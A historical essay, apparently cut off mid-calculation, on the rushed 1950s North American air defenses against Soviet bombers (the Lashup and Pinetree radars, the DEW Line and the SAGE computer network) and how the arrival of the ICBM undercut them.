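# SAGE and the DEW Line: North America's rushed bomber defenses and the arrival of the missile

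## Soviet bombers and the first North American radar networks, 1945 to 1951

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) and the Distant Early Warning Line (DEW Line) were the core of the defense the United States and Canada built against Soviet bombers in the 1950s. SAGE was a computer network that combined reports from many radars and steered fighters and missiles toward approaching aircraft. The DEW Line was a chain of radar stations near the 70th parallel, from Alaska to Baffin Island, that watched for bombers coming over the Arctic. In August 1957, within weeks of the main line's handover, the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon neither system could stop. The two governments cut back much of the bomber defense soon after finishing it. People planning defenses against AI systems face a similar difficulty, since methods of attack may change faster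 than anyone can build a defense.

The story begins in 1945, when North America had almost no working air defense and few people saw a need for one.

### What an air defense has to do

Air defense consists of four tasks: detection, identification, tracking, and interception. By the 1940s, defenders detected aircraft by radar, with a station sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes. An echo doesn't show whose aircraft it is, so they then identified it, mostly by checking whether an airliner or a friendly military flight should be in that place at that time. They tracked it by plotting successive positions to work out its course and speed. To intercept it, a controller on the ground directed a fighter pilot toward the point where the two aircraft would meet. Schaffel (1991) traces these requirements to the First World War in *The Emerging Shield*, the official Air Force history. According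 to Schaffel, most airmen concluded from them that a well-planned bomber attack would probably get through even if every step worked.

That lesson shaped American forces after 1945. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force in 1947, divided its combat units at home among three commands. Strategic Air Command (SAC) took the long-range bombers, Tactical Air Command supported armies in the field, and Air Defense Command (ADC) got what remained. SAC was meant to deter an attack by threatening devastating retaliation. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, told the Secretary of Defense in November 1949 that only this threat would deter the Soviets, though he also wanted the best air defense the country could afford.

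The American deterrent depended on bombers that could be destroyed on the ground. According to Schaffel, SAC in 1950 might have needed days to move enough bombers to forward bases and arm them with atomic weapons, and a Soviet first strike could have caught them during these preparations. Warning time, the interval between detecting an attack and its arrival, therefore mattered even to an air force that put little faith in defense. Interceptor pilots needed it to climb and find their targets, people in cities needed it to reach shelter, and SAC needed it to save the bombers that would strike back.

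### Radar without money, 1946 to 1949

Air Defense Command had two night-fighter squadrons on the day it began work, according to *Air Defense and National Policy*, a study by McMullen, the command's historian. One squadron existed only on paper, and the other had one officer and two airmen. No search radars were operating. The Army had built 95 coastal radar stations during the war but had torn down or mothballed all of them by the time it ended.

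The United States alone had the atomic bomb, and the public was not pressing for air defense. The Air Force was divided over whether to put up wartime radars at once or wait for better ones. A November 1947 plan named SUPREMACY called for 374 radars in the United States and 37 in Alaska by mid-1953, at a cost of $388 million. Congress adjourned in 1948 without holding hearings on it. General Gordon Saville, the Air Force's leading advocate of air defense, then produced a much smaller plan. In March 1949 Congress authorized a "permanent" network of 75 stations but appropriated no money to build them.

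In the meantime the Air Force took old radar sets out of storage and used them to build a network it called Lashup. *Searching the Skies* (Winkler, 1997), a study of the Cold War radar program, notes that crews literally lashed antennas to the tops of wooden platforms. An exercise in the northeast in June 1949 had 18 search radars but only five sets that could measure height, and controllers found it extremely hard to direct fighters to their targets.

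On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. An American weather plane picked up the debris east of the Kamchatka Peninsula, and its filter papers reached Alaska on 3 September. American intelligence had generally believed the Soviets were still about three years from a working bomb, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the research center whose origins are described below. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

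Five weeks later, on 29 October, Congress appropriated $5 million for the radars and allowed the Air Force to move another $50 million from its other accounts. The Air Force took $33 million from operations and maintenance and $17 million from aircraft purchases. On 2 December it ordered the Army's engineers to start work on the first 24 sites.

The test did not change the Air Force's order of priorities. At a staff conference on 30 September, some officers proposed giving air defense the same priority as the strategic bombers, but their colleagues quickly rejected the idea. The staff did, however, move air defense projects forward by one to three years. By the following spring they had settled on July 1952 as both the date when the Soviet threat would become dangerous and the earliest date by which they could have a minimum defense working.

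### What Soviet bombers could reach

The Tupolev Tu-4, a bomber that Soviet designers had patterned on the American B-29, could not fly from the Soviet Union to the main American cities and back. The U.S. Air Force intelligence estimate *The Threat of Action from Communist Air Forces* (1952) gives it a combat radius of 2,160 nautical miles (4,000 km) with a 10,000-pound bomb load, and a one-way range of 3,960 nautical miles (about 7,300 km). The Kola Peninsula, in the far northwest of the Soviet Union, lies roughly 3,500 nautical miles from the continental United States. The Tu-4 could reach every major target on one-way flights from there, from the Baltic coast and eastern Germany, or from the Chukotski Peninsula opposite Alaska. American planners assumed that Soviet commanders would accept the loss of the crews.

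Soviet atomic bombs were scarcer than Soviet bombers. NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper that argued for a large American military buildup, included intelligence estimates that the Soviet stockpile would reach 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952, and 200 by mid-1954 (reproduced in *Excerpts from NSC-68*). The paper treated 200 as the critical number because, if 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent reached their targets, a stockpile of that size meant about 100 explosions in the United States, according to a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*.

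American intelligence had fairly solid evidence of the Tu-4's range, because the aircraft was a copy of an American bomber, but much thinner evidence of how many the Soviets had. Intelligence officers had identified only 30 Tu-4s in operational units in early 1950, yet they expected 415 by the middle of that year and 1,200 by mid-1952. The October 1952 estimate was about 900, and analysts had reached even that lower figure largely by counting regiments and multiplying by the number of aircraft each was supposed to have. Evidence about bases was weaker still. Winkler reports that reconnaissance in the late 1940s found no sign of bomber bases under construction within striking distance of the continental United States. In the 1952 estimate, analysts could not confidently identify any airfield in the Chukotski area as a launching site.

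The Air Force knew very little about Soviet intentions and tactics. One analyst at RAND, the research institute that advised it, complained of having "a tremendous gamut of possibilities to worry about" and so always having to plan for the worst. The forecasts therefore described what the Soviets could do if they built everything they could and used it all at once. That is a defensible way to plan when being wrong might mean losing cities, but it led the forecasts to predict an early threat, which left little time to compare ways of meeting it.

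### Telephones and grease pencils

The air defenses meant to stop the Tu-4 relied on people to report and plot aircraft positions by hand. An operator at a radar station watched for a spot of light on a screen and read off its position. Others marked the position in grease pencil on plexiglass and sent it by telephone or teletype to a control center, where a second team plotted it alongside reports from neighboring stations. Staff there compared the track with the flight plans that pilots had filed. If no flight plan matched, a controller sent up a fighter and guided its pilot by radio.

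Each step took time, and the aircraft kept moving. In December 1950 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, complained that these methods were too slow, used telephone lines inefficiently and could not cope with heavy air traffic. A large raid would produce such traffic. A plotter who could follow a few aircraft by hand would fall behind when many appeared together, and the board would then show where the bombers had been some minutes earlier.

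Staff shortages made things worse. The 25th Air Division, which guarded the Pacific Northwest and had the most advanced part of Lashup, tried round-the-clock operation in February 1950 but soon had to go back to eight hours a day, five days a week. In June of that year, SAC bombers flew sixty mock strikes against Seattle and the atomic plant at Hanford, Washington, and the evaluators rated the defense unsatisfactory. In a high-altitude attack, the people of Seattle would have had time to take cover, but the fighters would probably not have saved the city. A low-altitude attack would probably have left people no time to take cover.

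A week after that exercise began, North Korea invaded the South. American commanders feared a wider war, and Congress added nearly $40 million for the radar program. From December 1950 pilots had to file flight plans before entering "air defense identification zones" around the country, which made the second of the four steps easier. An Air Force undersecretary promised Congress the whole permanent network by July 1951, but a strike at the General Electric radar plant, shortages of building materials and difficulties installing the new sets delayed it. When General Benjamin Chidlaw took over ADC later in 1951, one permanent station was working. Fourteen more began operating by the end of the year, and the network was nearly complete in late 1952, five years after the Air Force had approved its first plan for a national radar system.

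### The Pinetree Line

Bombers taking the short route from the Soviet Union would cross Canada first, so radars in the United States would detect them late. American and Canadian air force officers finished a joint plan for stations in Canada in July 1950, and the Canadian government formally authorized it on 1 August 1951. The plan became the Pinetree Line, 33 radar stations from Vancouver Island to Newfoundland and Labrador. The word "line" is loose, as *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, a history from the Canadian archives, describes stations scattered across the south of the country to protect its population and industry and the neighboring American states.

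The United States paid for two-thirds of the stations. It financed and manned 17 and financed another five that had Canadian crews, while Canada financed and manned 11. In November 1950, planners had guessed that the stations would cost $192 million and aimed to finish them by July 1952. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *early warning radar* gives a completion date of 1954 and a cost of $450 million, of which Canada paid $150 million. The archive history gives a lower figure of $216 million as of September 1954, but that covers only construction.

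Pinetree stations gave warning and directed fighters. At first they did both entirely by hand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*. The new network extended the old system's coverage but kept its methods, along with a weakness that more staff could not fix.

### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them. An aircraft below the horizon is invisible to a ground radar, however powerful the set. The atmosphere bends the waves down slightly, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as if its radius were a third larger than it is. The geometry then gives a simple rule, with heights in metres:

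distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √aircraft height)

For a radar antenna 25 m above flat ground and a bomber at 10,000 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√25 + √10,000), or about 430 km. For the same bomber at 150 m, it is 4.12 × (√25 + √150), or about 70 km. If the bomber flies at 400 km/h, a reasonable cruising speed for a propeller-driven bomber, the defenders have about 65 minutes in the first case and less than 11 in the second.

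The low approach shortens a radar's range by a factor of about 6.1. Because the area a radar covers depends on the square of its range, covering the same area takes about 37 times as many stations.

That ratio is an upper bound for the equipment of 1950. The basic Lashup radar had a range of only 165 miles (about 265 km), so its power, rather than the horizon, limited how far away it could detect high-flying aircraft. Using that range, the multiplier is about 14, which was still far beyond any budget then under discussion. Higher ground helps a little, although a radar network sometimes needs stations where there are no hills. The Pinetree builders generally put each station on the highest point in its area, and an antenna 400 m above the surrounding land would detect the low bomber at about 130 km.

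The Air Force temporarily filled the gap by reviving the Ground Observer Corps, civilian volunteers who watched the sky and telephoned their sightings to "filter centers", which passed the reports on to radar stations. The first nationwide test, in June 1951, involved 210,000 volunteers and 8,000 observation posts. According to Schaffel, a report took more than eight minutes on average to get from the observer to the radar station. A bomber flying at 400 km/h covers more than 50 km in that time.

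### The Valley Committee

George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, visited a radar station in the autumn of 1949, after news of the Soviet bomb. He found wartime equipment, barely trained operators, and a dependence on high-frequency radio, which a nuclear explosion would badly disrupt. He put his worries in a letter on 8 November. By mid-December the Air Force had made him chairman of a committee of eight scientists, officially the Air Defense Systems Engineering Committee, which met weekly from 20 January 1950.

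The committee started from the attacker's point of view. A bomber crossing the polar region at high altitude would detect a ground radar before the radar could detect it, because the pulse reaches the aircraft directly while the radar receives only a faint echo. The crew could then descend and fly under the beam. Low flight burns more fuel, but according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account, the committee found that a bomber would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey, so it would lose little range. The gaps between the existing radars would give a low-flying aircraft a clear path to almost any American city.

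In March 1950 the committee estimated that the system the Air Force was planning for 1952 would destroy about 10 percent of attacking bombers. It later thought 30 percent might be possible if all the equipment and crews performed at their best. In February 1951 Vandenberg told the public to expect no more than 30 percent. After Chidlaw took command, he consulted RAND, a Pentagon evaluation group and Valley's own team, and all three told him that even 10 percent might be too optimistic under some conditions. No Soviet raid had tested these calculations, but they agreed on the order of magnitude. Together with NSC 68's figures, they meant that most of the bombs would reach their targets.

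Radars carried by aircraft or satellites were not an option in 1950, so the committee saw closely spaced ground radars as the only remedy for the low-altitude gap. But tracking bombers across many stations was difficult. A radar with a range of 70 km can follow a bomber flying at 400 km/h for at most 21 minutes before a neighboring station has to pick it up. Where coverage overlaps, two or three stations report the same aircraft at slightly different positions, and someone has to decide whether the marks on the board represent one bomber or three. Operators using telephones and grease pencils cannot keep up with these reports when dozens of stations are tracking a large raid.

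Valley and his colleagues compared the permanent network to an animal that was "lame, purblind, and idiot-like", and they considered the idiocy its worst defect. They thought better weapons, communications or radars would do little good without a brain to connect them. According to MITRE, which later did systems engineering for SAGE, they recommended that radars send their data automatically to a central computer, which would track the aircraft and help direct the weapons. The computer would have to work in real time, fast enough for a controller to act on its results while the bomber was still in the air. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers looking for such a machine, they dismissed him as a crackpot. He found one on his own campus, the unfinished Whirlwind, which MIT engineers had begun as part of a flight simulator for the Navy.

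## The decision to build quickly, 1951 to 1954

Valley and his colleagues had found a computer by the end of 1950, but nobody was yet building an air defense around it. Early in 1951 the Air Force asked MIT to study air defense as a whole. The study, Project Charles, brought together 28 scientists and engineers, only 11 of them from MIT, under F. W. Loomis, a physicist from the University of Illinois. Valley led the panel on aircraft warning and control. As McMullen recounts in *The Aerospace Defense Command and Antibomber Defense* (1973), the group told the Air Force on 1 August 1951 that high-speed digital computers would be important in air defense. It proposed testing this by connecting Whirlwind to 10 to 15 radars in a trial network called the Cape Cod system. In September the Air Force gave MIT a contract for the work, and MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to do it. Thomas Finletter, the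 Secretary of the Air Force, compared the laboratory to the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb.

The Cape Cod system was an experiment, and the Air Force could still have changed or dropped the idea after seeing the results. A year later a group of scientists meeting at MIT asked for a full-scale construction program in the Arctic, with a deadline little more than two years away.

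### The Summer Study

MIT president James Killian traced the new study to doubts about whether Lincoln's work on air defense was thorough enough. The MIT physicist Jerrold Zacharias organized and led this Summer Study. From June to August 1952, about twenty scientists and engineers worked on it full time in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with roughly as many part-time consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

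Albert Hill, the head of Lincoln Laboratory, told the Air Staff that the group would first look for a way to get three to six hours' warning of approaching aircraft, then work out what interceptor force could best use that warning, and finally examine defenses against ICBMs. General Laurence Craigie, who ran Air Force development, also wanted an estimate of when such missiles would become dangerous. ICBMs were therefore on the agenda five years before the Soviet Union flew one. According to Schaffel, though, the group's final report dealt mainly with early warning of bombers.

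The scientists concluded that existing and planned defenses would destroy at most 20 percent of attacking bombers. They thought a concentrated effort, along with technical breakthroughs that they expected but did not yet have, could raise the figure to 60 or 70 percent. The improvements would cost several billion dollars and included automatic control of the whole system, better interceptors, air-to-air missiles, and the DEW Line.

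The argument for the line was about timing. In a passage preserved in the ADC Historical Division's history of the DEW Line, the scientists wrote that no defense can begin to work effectively until the defenders have "unequivocal information" that the enemy has begun to attack. A country cannot keep every fighter in the air or its cities empty for months, so it takes such steps when it knows bombers are coming. A fighter on alert needs minutes, while dispersing a bomber force or evacuating a city takes hours. The scientists called the benefit of extra warning very great but admitted that it was difficult to evaluate. An earlier civil defense study, Project East River, had concluded that the interceptor and bomber forces needed three or four hours to get ready.

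The line had to go so far north to give the defenders hours of warning, which shrank as bombers got faster. The 70th parallel is about 2,300 km north of the 49th, which forms most of the western border between Canada and the United States. A propeller-driven bomber flying at 400 km/h takes nearly six hours to cover that distance, and a jet flying at 800 km/h takes a little under three.

New equipment seemed likely to keep the line cheap. Engineers had developed a radar alarm that sounded when an aircraft came into view, so nobody had to watch a screen around the clock. The scientists thought that ten people could run a station and that the stations could stand 75 to 125 miles (120 to 200 km) apart. They estimated that the line would cost about $370 million to build and $106 million a year to run. Those figures covered a zone from Alaska to Greenland, with extensions over the sea to Hawaii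 and Scotland.

The group wanted survey parties in the Arctic early in 1953, construction that summer, and the northernmost part of the line working by the end of 1954. It took the 1954 date from intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union would by then have enough atomic bombs to threaten North America seriously. The builders would have to fit development, testing and construction into the time that remained, so the group recommended a "crash" project, in which later stages of work begin before engineers have finished the earlier ones.

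### Reasons to go slower

The Air Force had sponsored Lincoln Laboratory, but its leaders opposed this recommendation. They expected any large new program to take money from SAC's bombers and so weaken the deterrent. Brigadier General John Gerhart warned in November 1952 that the National Security Council, the president's committee on defense and foreign policy, might force the Air Force to spend "billions on defense gadgetry" at the expense of its striking power. Gerhart and his colleagues were worried about the whole package of defenses, and the DEW Line would account for only a small part of its cost.

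In March 1953 General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that a defense that stopped 25 percent of attacking bombers was highly efficient, and that the money needed to raise that figure would do more good if spent on the offensive force. He was thinking about how to deter a Soviet attack. The scientists wanted to limit the number of bombs that would land if deterrence failed, and for that purpose the difference between 25 and 65 percent was enormous.

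Air Force officers also doubted that the equipment was ready. Nobody had yet shown that a chain of radar stations could work through an Arctic winter, or that its crews could reliably send a warning south. Major General James Briggs, who led an official review of the proposal, reported in October 1952 that much of the equipment was still "in the embryonic stages of development". He argued that without adequate tests, the government could spend millions and gain little security.

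Critics compared the line with the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German armies bypassed in 1940. They feared that Americans would feel safe behind a barrier that could not win a war. The scientists had expected this objection. They argued that France's mistake was relying on a single weapon, and that the United States was repeating it by relying on a retaliatory force as its only defense. This answers the charge of overreliance on defense, because they wanted both a defense and a bomber force, but it does not show that an attacker could not get past the line.

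Air Defense Command would have gained the most from a larger program, but its commander, General Chidlaw, also urged caution. He worried that someone in high office would "push the panic button" and that the country would then spend past the point of diminishing returns. In October 1952 he recommended building a simpler control system, designed at the University of Michigan, to be ready for bombers in 1955. He wanted Lincoln's more ambitious system redirected toward ballistic missiles.

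RAND analysts set out a different order of work in *Distant Early Warning in the Defense of the United States* (RM-1031), dated 24 November 1952. They agreed that an Arctic line might be desirable but wanted other measures first:

- low-altitude radar coverage inside the United States
- radar-carrying aircraft and ships off the coasts
- more and better short-range weapons, such as the Army's Nike missile, around coastal cities and SAC bases

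They advised against committing to the line until someone had demonstrated communications from the Arctic to the United States. This sequence made sense because, even with warning from an Arctic line, a bomber could still reach its target through the low-altitude gaps farther south.

RAND also argued that measures such as building shelters, using alternative bases and keeping more aircraft on alert would protect SAC's bombers better than a warning line. Shelters and dispersal would have kept some of their value against missiles. Vandenberg did come to see warning as protection for SAC. The Air Force was bringing bombers home from overseas, and SAC had 30 bases in the continental United States in 1954, up from 17 six years earlier. Vandenberg expected Soviet crews to aim many of their bombs at those bases. But many Air Force leaders thought a crisis would come before any attack and give SAC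 time to go on alert, so they considered the distant line useful but not urgent.

### Truman's order and the newspaper dispute

The Air Force did not send the Summer Study's report to the National Security Council, but Jack Gorrie, who headed the government's mobilization planning board, took the case there on 24 September 1952. President Truman asked the Defense Department whether a warning line was feasible and what it would cost. Briggs replied in October that the line was unwarranted at that time and advised more research, and Truman accepted his advice. The Defense Department found $20 million for communications equipment and experimental stations, and Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone company, took on the Arctic tests. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, appointed a committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to weigh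 the line against other needs.

On 31 December 1952, three weeks before leaving office, Truman approved NSC 139 without waiting for the committee or the tests. The order called for a system giving three to six hours' warning from any likely direction, with as much as possible working by the end of 1954 and all of it by the end of 1955. The text, which the council's acting executive secretary, Gleason, circulated as *Statement of Policy on an Early Warning System*, added $75 million for the next fiscal year, and neither sum was to be treated as a limit. Schaffel credits Secretary of State Dean Acheson and his planning chief, Paul Nitze, with persuading Truman. Nitze had attended many of the Summer Study's meetings.

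The text of NSC 139 shows that the council did act on the Summer Study's proposal for a warning line in 1952, although McMullen writes that it took no affirmative action on the study's proposals that year. Truman kept the order secret because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, feared the public would think the military was turning from offense to defense.

The public soon heard about the dispute anyway. Joseph and Stewart Alsop, widely read newspaper columnists, had already called for another $4 billion a year and predicted that the money could produce an almost leakproof defense within three or four years. That went well beyond the Summer Study's 60 to 70 percent. Late in 1952 they obtained the group's report or a summary of it, but held their story at the Air Force's request. They published it on 16 and 20 March 1953, after Vandenberg's testimony, and accused the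 Air Force of suppressing technology that could greatly improve the country's defenses.

An unsigned article in *Fortune* that May made the opposite accusation. Its writer, Charles Murphy, an Air Force Reserve officer, described a small group of scientists called ZORC, after the initials of Zacharias, Oppenheimer and two colleagues. They supposedly wanted a perfect air defense that would make SAC unnecessary. The Air Force's former chief scientist raised the story again in 1954, at the hearings that ended with Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. Schaffel found no evidence for the conspiracy and dismissed the group's existence as hearsay, while McMullen repeated the story citing only *Fortune*. Readers of both versions saw a choice between SAC and a perfect shield, but the Summer Study had wanted a balance of forces, and the Air Force supported an eventual northern line if tests showed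 that it worked.

When Kelly's committee reported in May 1953, both camps claimed victory. It called the strategic bombers the principal defense of the United States and saw no need for a crash program. But it also wanted better warning than existing plans provided for, supported Lincoln's automatic control system, and favored a far northern line if the experiments succeeded.

### The 1953 decision

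President Eisenhower had taken office in January 1953 promising to balance the budget and cut taxes. His advisers split over air defense. Vice President Richard Nixon and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted a larger program, while the Treasury Secretary, the budget director and the new Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, opposed one. Wilson ordered another study, under Harold Bull, a retired general who had served on Eisenhower's wartime staff.

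Bull reported on 22 July that the existing defenses posed an "unacceptable risk" to national survival. His committee gave first priority to the Mid-Canada Line, a chain of aircraft detectors that Canada wanted along the 55th parallel, and its extensions over the sea. It gave second priority to Lincoln's computer system, low-altitude radars, a force of 75 interceptor squadrons, and the DEW Line if its tests succeeded. The Summer Study's supporters could point to the scale of this program, but its priorities were close to what the Air Force wanted.

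Schaffel puts the cost at $34 billion, and McMullen puts it at $18 to 25 billion over five years. The fiscal year 1954 budget included $4.3 billion for improving air defense. At that rate, spending $34 billion would have taken about eight years, well past any date by which planners expected the Soviet threat to mature.

On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device, less than a year after the first such American test. According to Schaffel, an aircraft could carry the Soviet weapon, unlike the first American one. A thermonuclear bomb can be far more powerful than the atomic bombs of the 1940s, so each bomber that got through could do more damage. McMullen believed that news of the explosion ended the opposition to massive spending. The timing fits his account, but the test cannot explain the Bull report, which came three weeks earlier. Admiral Arthur Radford, the new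 chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said publicly that he had expected such a test and that it would not greatly change military plans, though he agreed that air defense had to improve.

Radford was more skeptical in private. In the published extracts from the National Security Council (1953) meeting of 24 September, he complained that most of the studies rested on assumptions about what the enemy could do, which could lead to "an impossible program". He doubted that crews could watch empty skies day and night for years. He guessed that radar operators who started out 80 percent efficient might fall to 30 percent if no enemy aircraft appeared. He also expected trained people to run short before money did.

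Eisenhower pointed out that one of the new American B-52 bombers had easily outrun an F-86 fighter in a recent test at Seattle, and he wondered what use such fighters would be against bombers that flew so fast and so high. Radford conceded the point and said guided missiles could probably stop them. The president's larger fear was that permanent preparations for war would turn the country into a "garrison state". He also warned that weapons bought in advance would become obsolete and be expensive to maintain.

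Nobody at the meeting promised a complete defense, and Wilson said that no program could provide one. Nixon asked whether this program was large enough to answer the Alsops. C. D. Jackson, a presidential adviser, argued that delay would be a grave mistake because the public wrongly believed the administration was doing nothing. The council adopted the policy without resolving its doubts. Its executive secretary, Lay, recorded in *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* that Eisenhower had approved the policy, NSC 159/4, as a guide for current and future programs. The Defense Department had until 15 November to define some of those programs more precisely.

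McMullen dates the main decision to 6 October and identifies it with NSC 162, a separate paper on overall defense policy. Documents published by the State Department show the National Security Council still discussing that paper on 7 and 13 October. The council adopted it on 29 October (National Security Council, 1953). The government therefore approved the bomber defenses in two steps, first as a separate program and then as part of Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy. That strategy gave priority to nuclear retaliation, paired it with an effective continental defense, and relied less on large conventional forces. According to McMullen, officials expected to spend $20 billion on continental defense over five years.

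The Air Force moved quickly. On 28 October its governing council requested money in the 1955 budget for the buildings that Lincoln's system would need. On 2 December it endorsed 323 gap-filler radars, small unattended sets placed between the large stations to detect low-flying aircraft. In January 1954 it added five "Texas Towers", radar platforms on the seabed off the Atlantic coast. The National Security Council (1954) considered another continental defense policy, NSC 5408, that February. The DEW Line still depended on Western Electric's tests.

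### How 1957 became the year of greatest danger

American planners had been naming a year of greatest danger since 1950. That spring the Air Staff chose July 1952. The Joint Chiefs chose 1954, when, according to NSC 68, the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs. Truman moved the date to 1955 in NSC 139. By early 1954 the National Security Council believed the Soviets would not have a significant capability for strategic nuclear attack until July 1957. Between 1950 and 1954 the date slipped by five years, and each new date was two to four years away when it was chosen.

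The delay in Soviet bomber production plausibly explains the last change. At the end of 1953, the Tu-4 was still the only Soviet bomber in service that arguably had intercontinental range. The Soviets had built only one prototype of each of its successors, the jet-powered Bison and the turboprop Bear. They would need several years to produce either one in numbers, and their bomber force turned out much smaller than the Americans had forecast. Estimates of the Soviet atomic stockpile were also uncertain. Schaffel gives about 200 bombs for 1953 in one place and 50 in another.

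A date later than 1957 could have allowed more time for testing before construction. According to McMullen, however, officials in Washington treated 1957 as a deadline for national survival and did not let cost limit them. Within a short time they approved the DEW Line, the computer system that became SAGE, new interceptors and several other expensive projects. Most of the equipment was still in development, so the approvals cost little in 1954 and 1955. The large contracts and the first serious cuts came in 1956.

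### RAND's forecast of the missile

RAND issued a study of the whole air defense problem in December 1953, just as the Air Force was beginning the build-up. The study was almost certainly *Active Air Defense of the United States, 1954-1960*, dated 1 December. A related RAND memorandum (1954) describes it as a comparison of development, purchasing and deployment choices at several levels of spending.

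According to Schaffel, the analysts thought that once the Soviets had ICBMs, almost all of the air defenses would become outdated, though they would still be of some use against any bombers that remained. They guessed that the missile threat would be real by 1960. If the danger from bombers peaked in 1957, the new defenses would have about three years before facing a weapon they could not stop. At the 1954 rate of spending, the government would still be paying for the $34 billion version of the Bull program then.

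RAND nevertheless did not oppose the build-up. Its analysts expected Soviet bombers to remain dangerous for the foreseeable future, and having no defense against them would have invited a bomber attack. They recommended against starting any major new weapon system that would be useful only against bombers. They also advised the government to study missile defense more intensively, keep reviewing the intelligence on Soviet missiles, and later shift gradually from bomber defense to missile defense. Following this advice would protect the country while bombers were the main threat and limit what it would lose when missiles arrived.

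The plan depended partly on the mistaken assumption by RAND's analysts that major parts of the air defense system, including SAGE, could also work against missiles. Supporters of Lincoln's system had likewise suggested that advanced radars and a new long-range interceptor missile might allow it to defend against ballistic missiles, and Chidlaw had wanted to develop it in that direction. But SAGE's designers were building it to defend against aircraft. An ICBM warhead travels through space at roughly 7 km per second, far above the aircraft that the network's radars were meant to track, and no interceptor of the time could reach it. By 1956 the joint command responsible for continental air defense was telling the Joint Chiefs that its existing and planned equipment would have limited value against ballistic missiles.

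The mistake made the gradual shift look cheaper than it was. If SAGE could later defend against missiles, the money spent on it in the 1950s would keep much of its value. Otherwise, the government was paying for a large computer network to counter bombers and would need another system for missiles.

Other RAND researchers were less reassuring. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded that the protection planned or recommended for SAC in the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an ICBM that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviets might be able to build such a missile by the end of the decade. They called their work a first and somewhat primitive look, and said they had done it four or five months before writing the paper, which places it close to the council's decisions of autumn 1953.

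The Defense Department did not adopt RAND's gradual shift at once because, in Schaffel's account, it knew too little about Soviet plans for ICBMs. In a 1954 estimate, for example, CIA analysts had no evidence to confirm or deny that the Soviet Union was producing missiles. They expected Soviet commanders to rely mainly on aircraft as long as nuclear weapons were scarce and bombers could get through without unacceptable losses. The Army and the Air Force were also running separate missile defense projects, and defense officials had put off deciding which service was responsible.

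Officials were reasonably cautious about the unproven missile threat, but they had been less cautious about bombers. They had approved a multibillion-dollar defense based on forecasts of a Soviet fleet whose most dangerous aircraft existed only as prototypes. For missiles, they waited for firmer evidence, which electronic intelligence and high-altitude reconnaissance flights supplied only in the second half of the 1950s, when the bomber defenses were under construction.

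## SAGE: how the computer network worked and how it was built, 1950 to 1959

While officials waited for firmer evidence about Soviet missiles, Lincoln Laboratory and its contractors were building SAGE to stop bombers. The Air Force divided the country into sectors and planned a direction center for each, a four-story concrete building housing a large computer. More than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen worked at each center, because the designers relied on people to decide which aircraft were hostile and what to send against them.

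### From radar echo to track

A radar station measures an aircraft's distance from the time its echo takes to return, and its direction from where the antenna is pointing. At SAGE stations, a Burroughs machine called the AN/FST-2 converted these measurements into digital messages and sent them to the direction center by telephone line. *Sage*, a description of the system by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who worked on it, gives the speed of these lines as 1,300 bits per second. At the center, equipment wrote each message onto a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stored data until the computer was free to read it. The equipment also recorded when each message arrived, because the computer might not use it for several seconds, and the aircraft would have moved by then.

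Each station measured from its own position, so the computer had to put all the reports on one map. If a station is x₀ km east and y₀ km north of some chosen point, and it detects an aircraft at distance r and bearing θ (measured clockwise from north), the aircraft's position is:

x = x₀ + r sin θ

y = y₀ + r cos θ

Suppose the chosen point is a fighter base. A radar 60 km east and 240 km north of the base picks up an echo 100 km away on a bearing of 37 degrees. Another radar, 200 km east and 260 km north of the base, picks up an echo 100 km away on a bearing of 307 degrees. Both echoes come from the same place, 120 km east and 320 km north of the base, so they are very probably one bomber.

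The computer followed the bomber by comparing new radar echoes with the positions it predicted for aircraft it was already tracking. James Wong, who worked on the program that scheduled all the others, said in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Computer Museum History Center, 1998), a transcript of talks on SAGE, that the designers based the computer's cycle on a 15-second radar sweep. A bomber flying due south at 800 km/h covers 3.3 km in that time. When an echo appeared near a predicted position, the computer extended the track and corrected its estimate of the aircraft's speed and heading. Echoes far from every prediction could be new aircraft or noise. Operators helped to start tracks by pointing a light gun, a handheld sensor, at spots on their screens. Separate height-finding radars supplied the altitude.

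As in the manual system, people identified each track by comparing it with flight plans. An Air Force identification service sent the plans to the center by teletype, and clerks punched them onto cards for the computer. If operators in the identification room decided a track was hostile, an alarm sounded in the weapons room.

Each operator sat at a console with a keyboard for sending instructions to the computer and a 19-inch screen that could show a map of the sector with its tracks. Every two and a half seconds the computer produced about 200 different displays. Operators could choose what to see, such as hostile tracks only, but the computer could also force an urgent display onto a screen.

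### Directing an interception

A senior officer looked over the threat and assigned the track to a weapons director, who chose a fighter or a missile. An intercept director then supervised the attack. At this stage, the computer mainly calculated where the weapon could meet the target.

Take the bomber from the example, 120 km east and 320 km north of the fighter base, flying due south at 800 km/h. A fighter leaves the base at 1,000 km/h. After t hours the bomber is 120 km east and 320 − 800t km north, and the fighter has flown 1,000t km. They meet when

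120² + (320 − 800t)² = (1,000t)²

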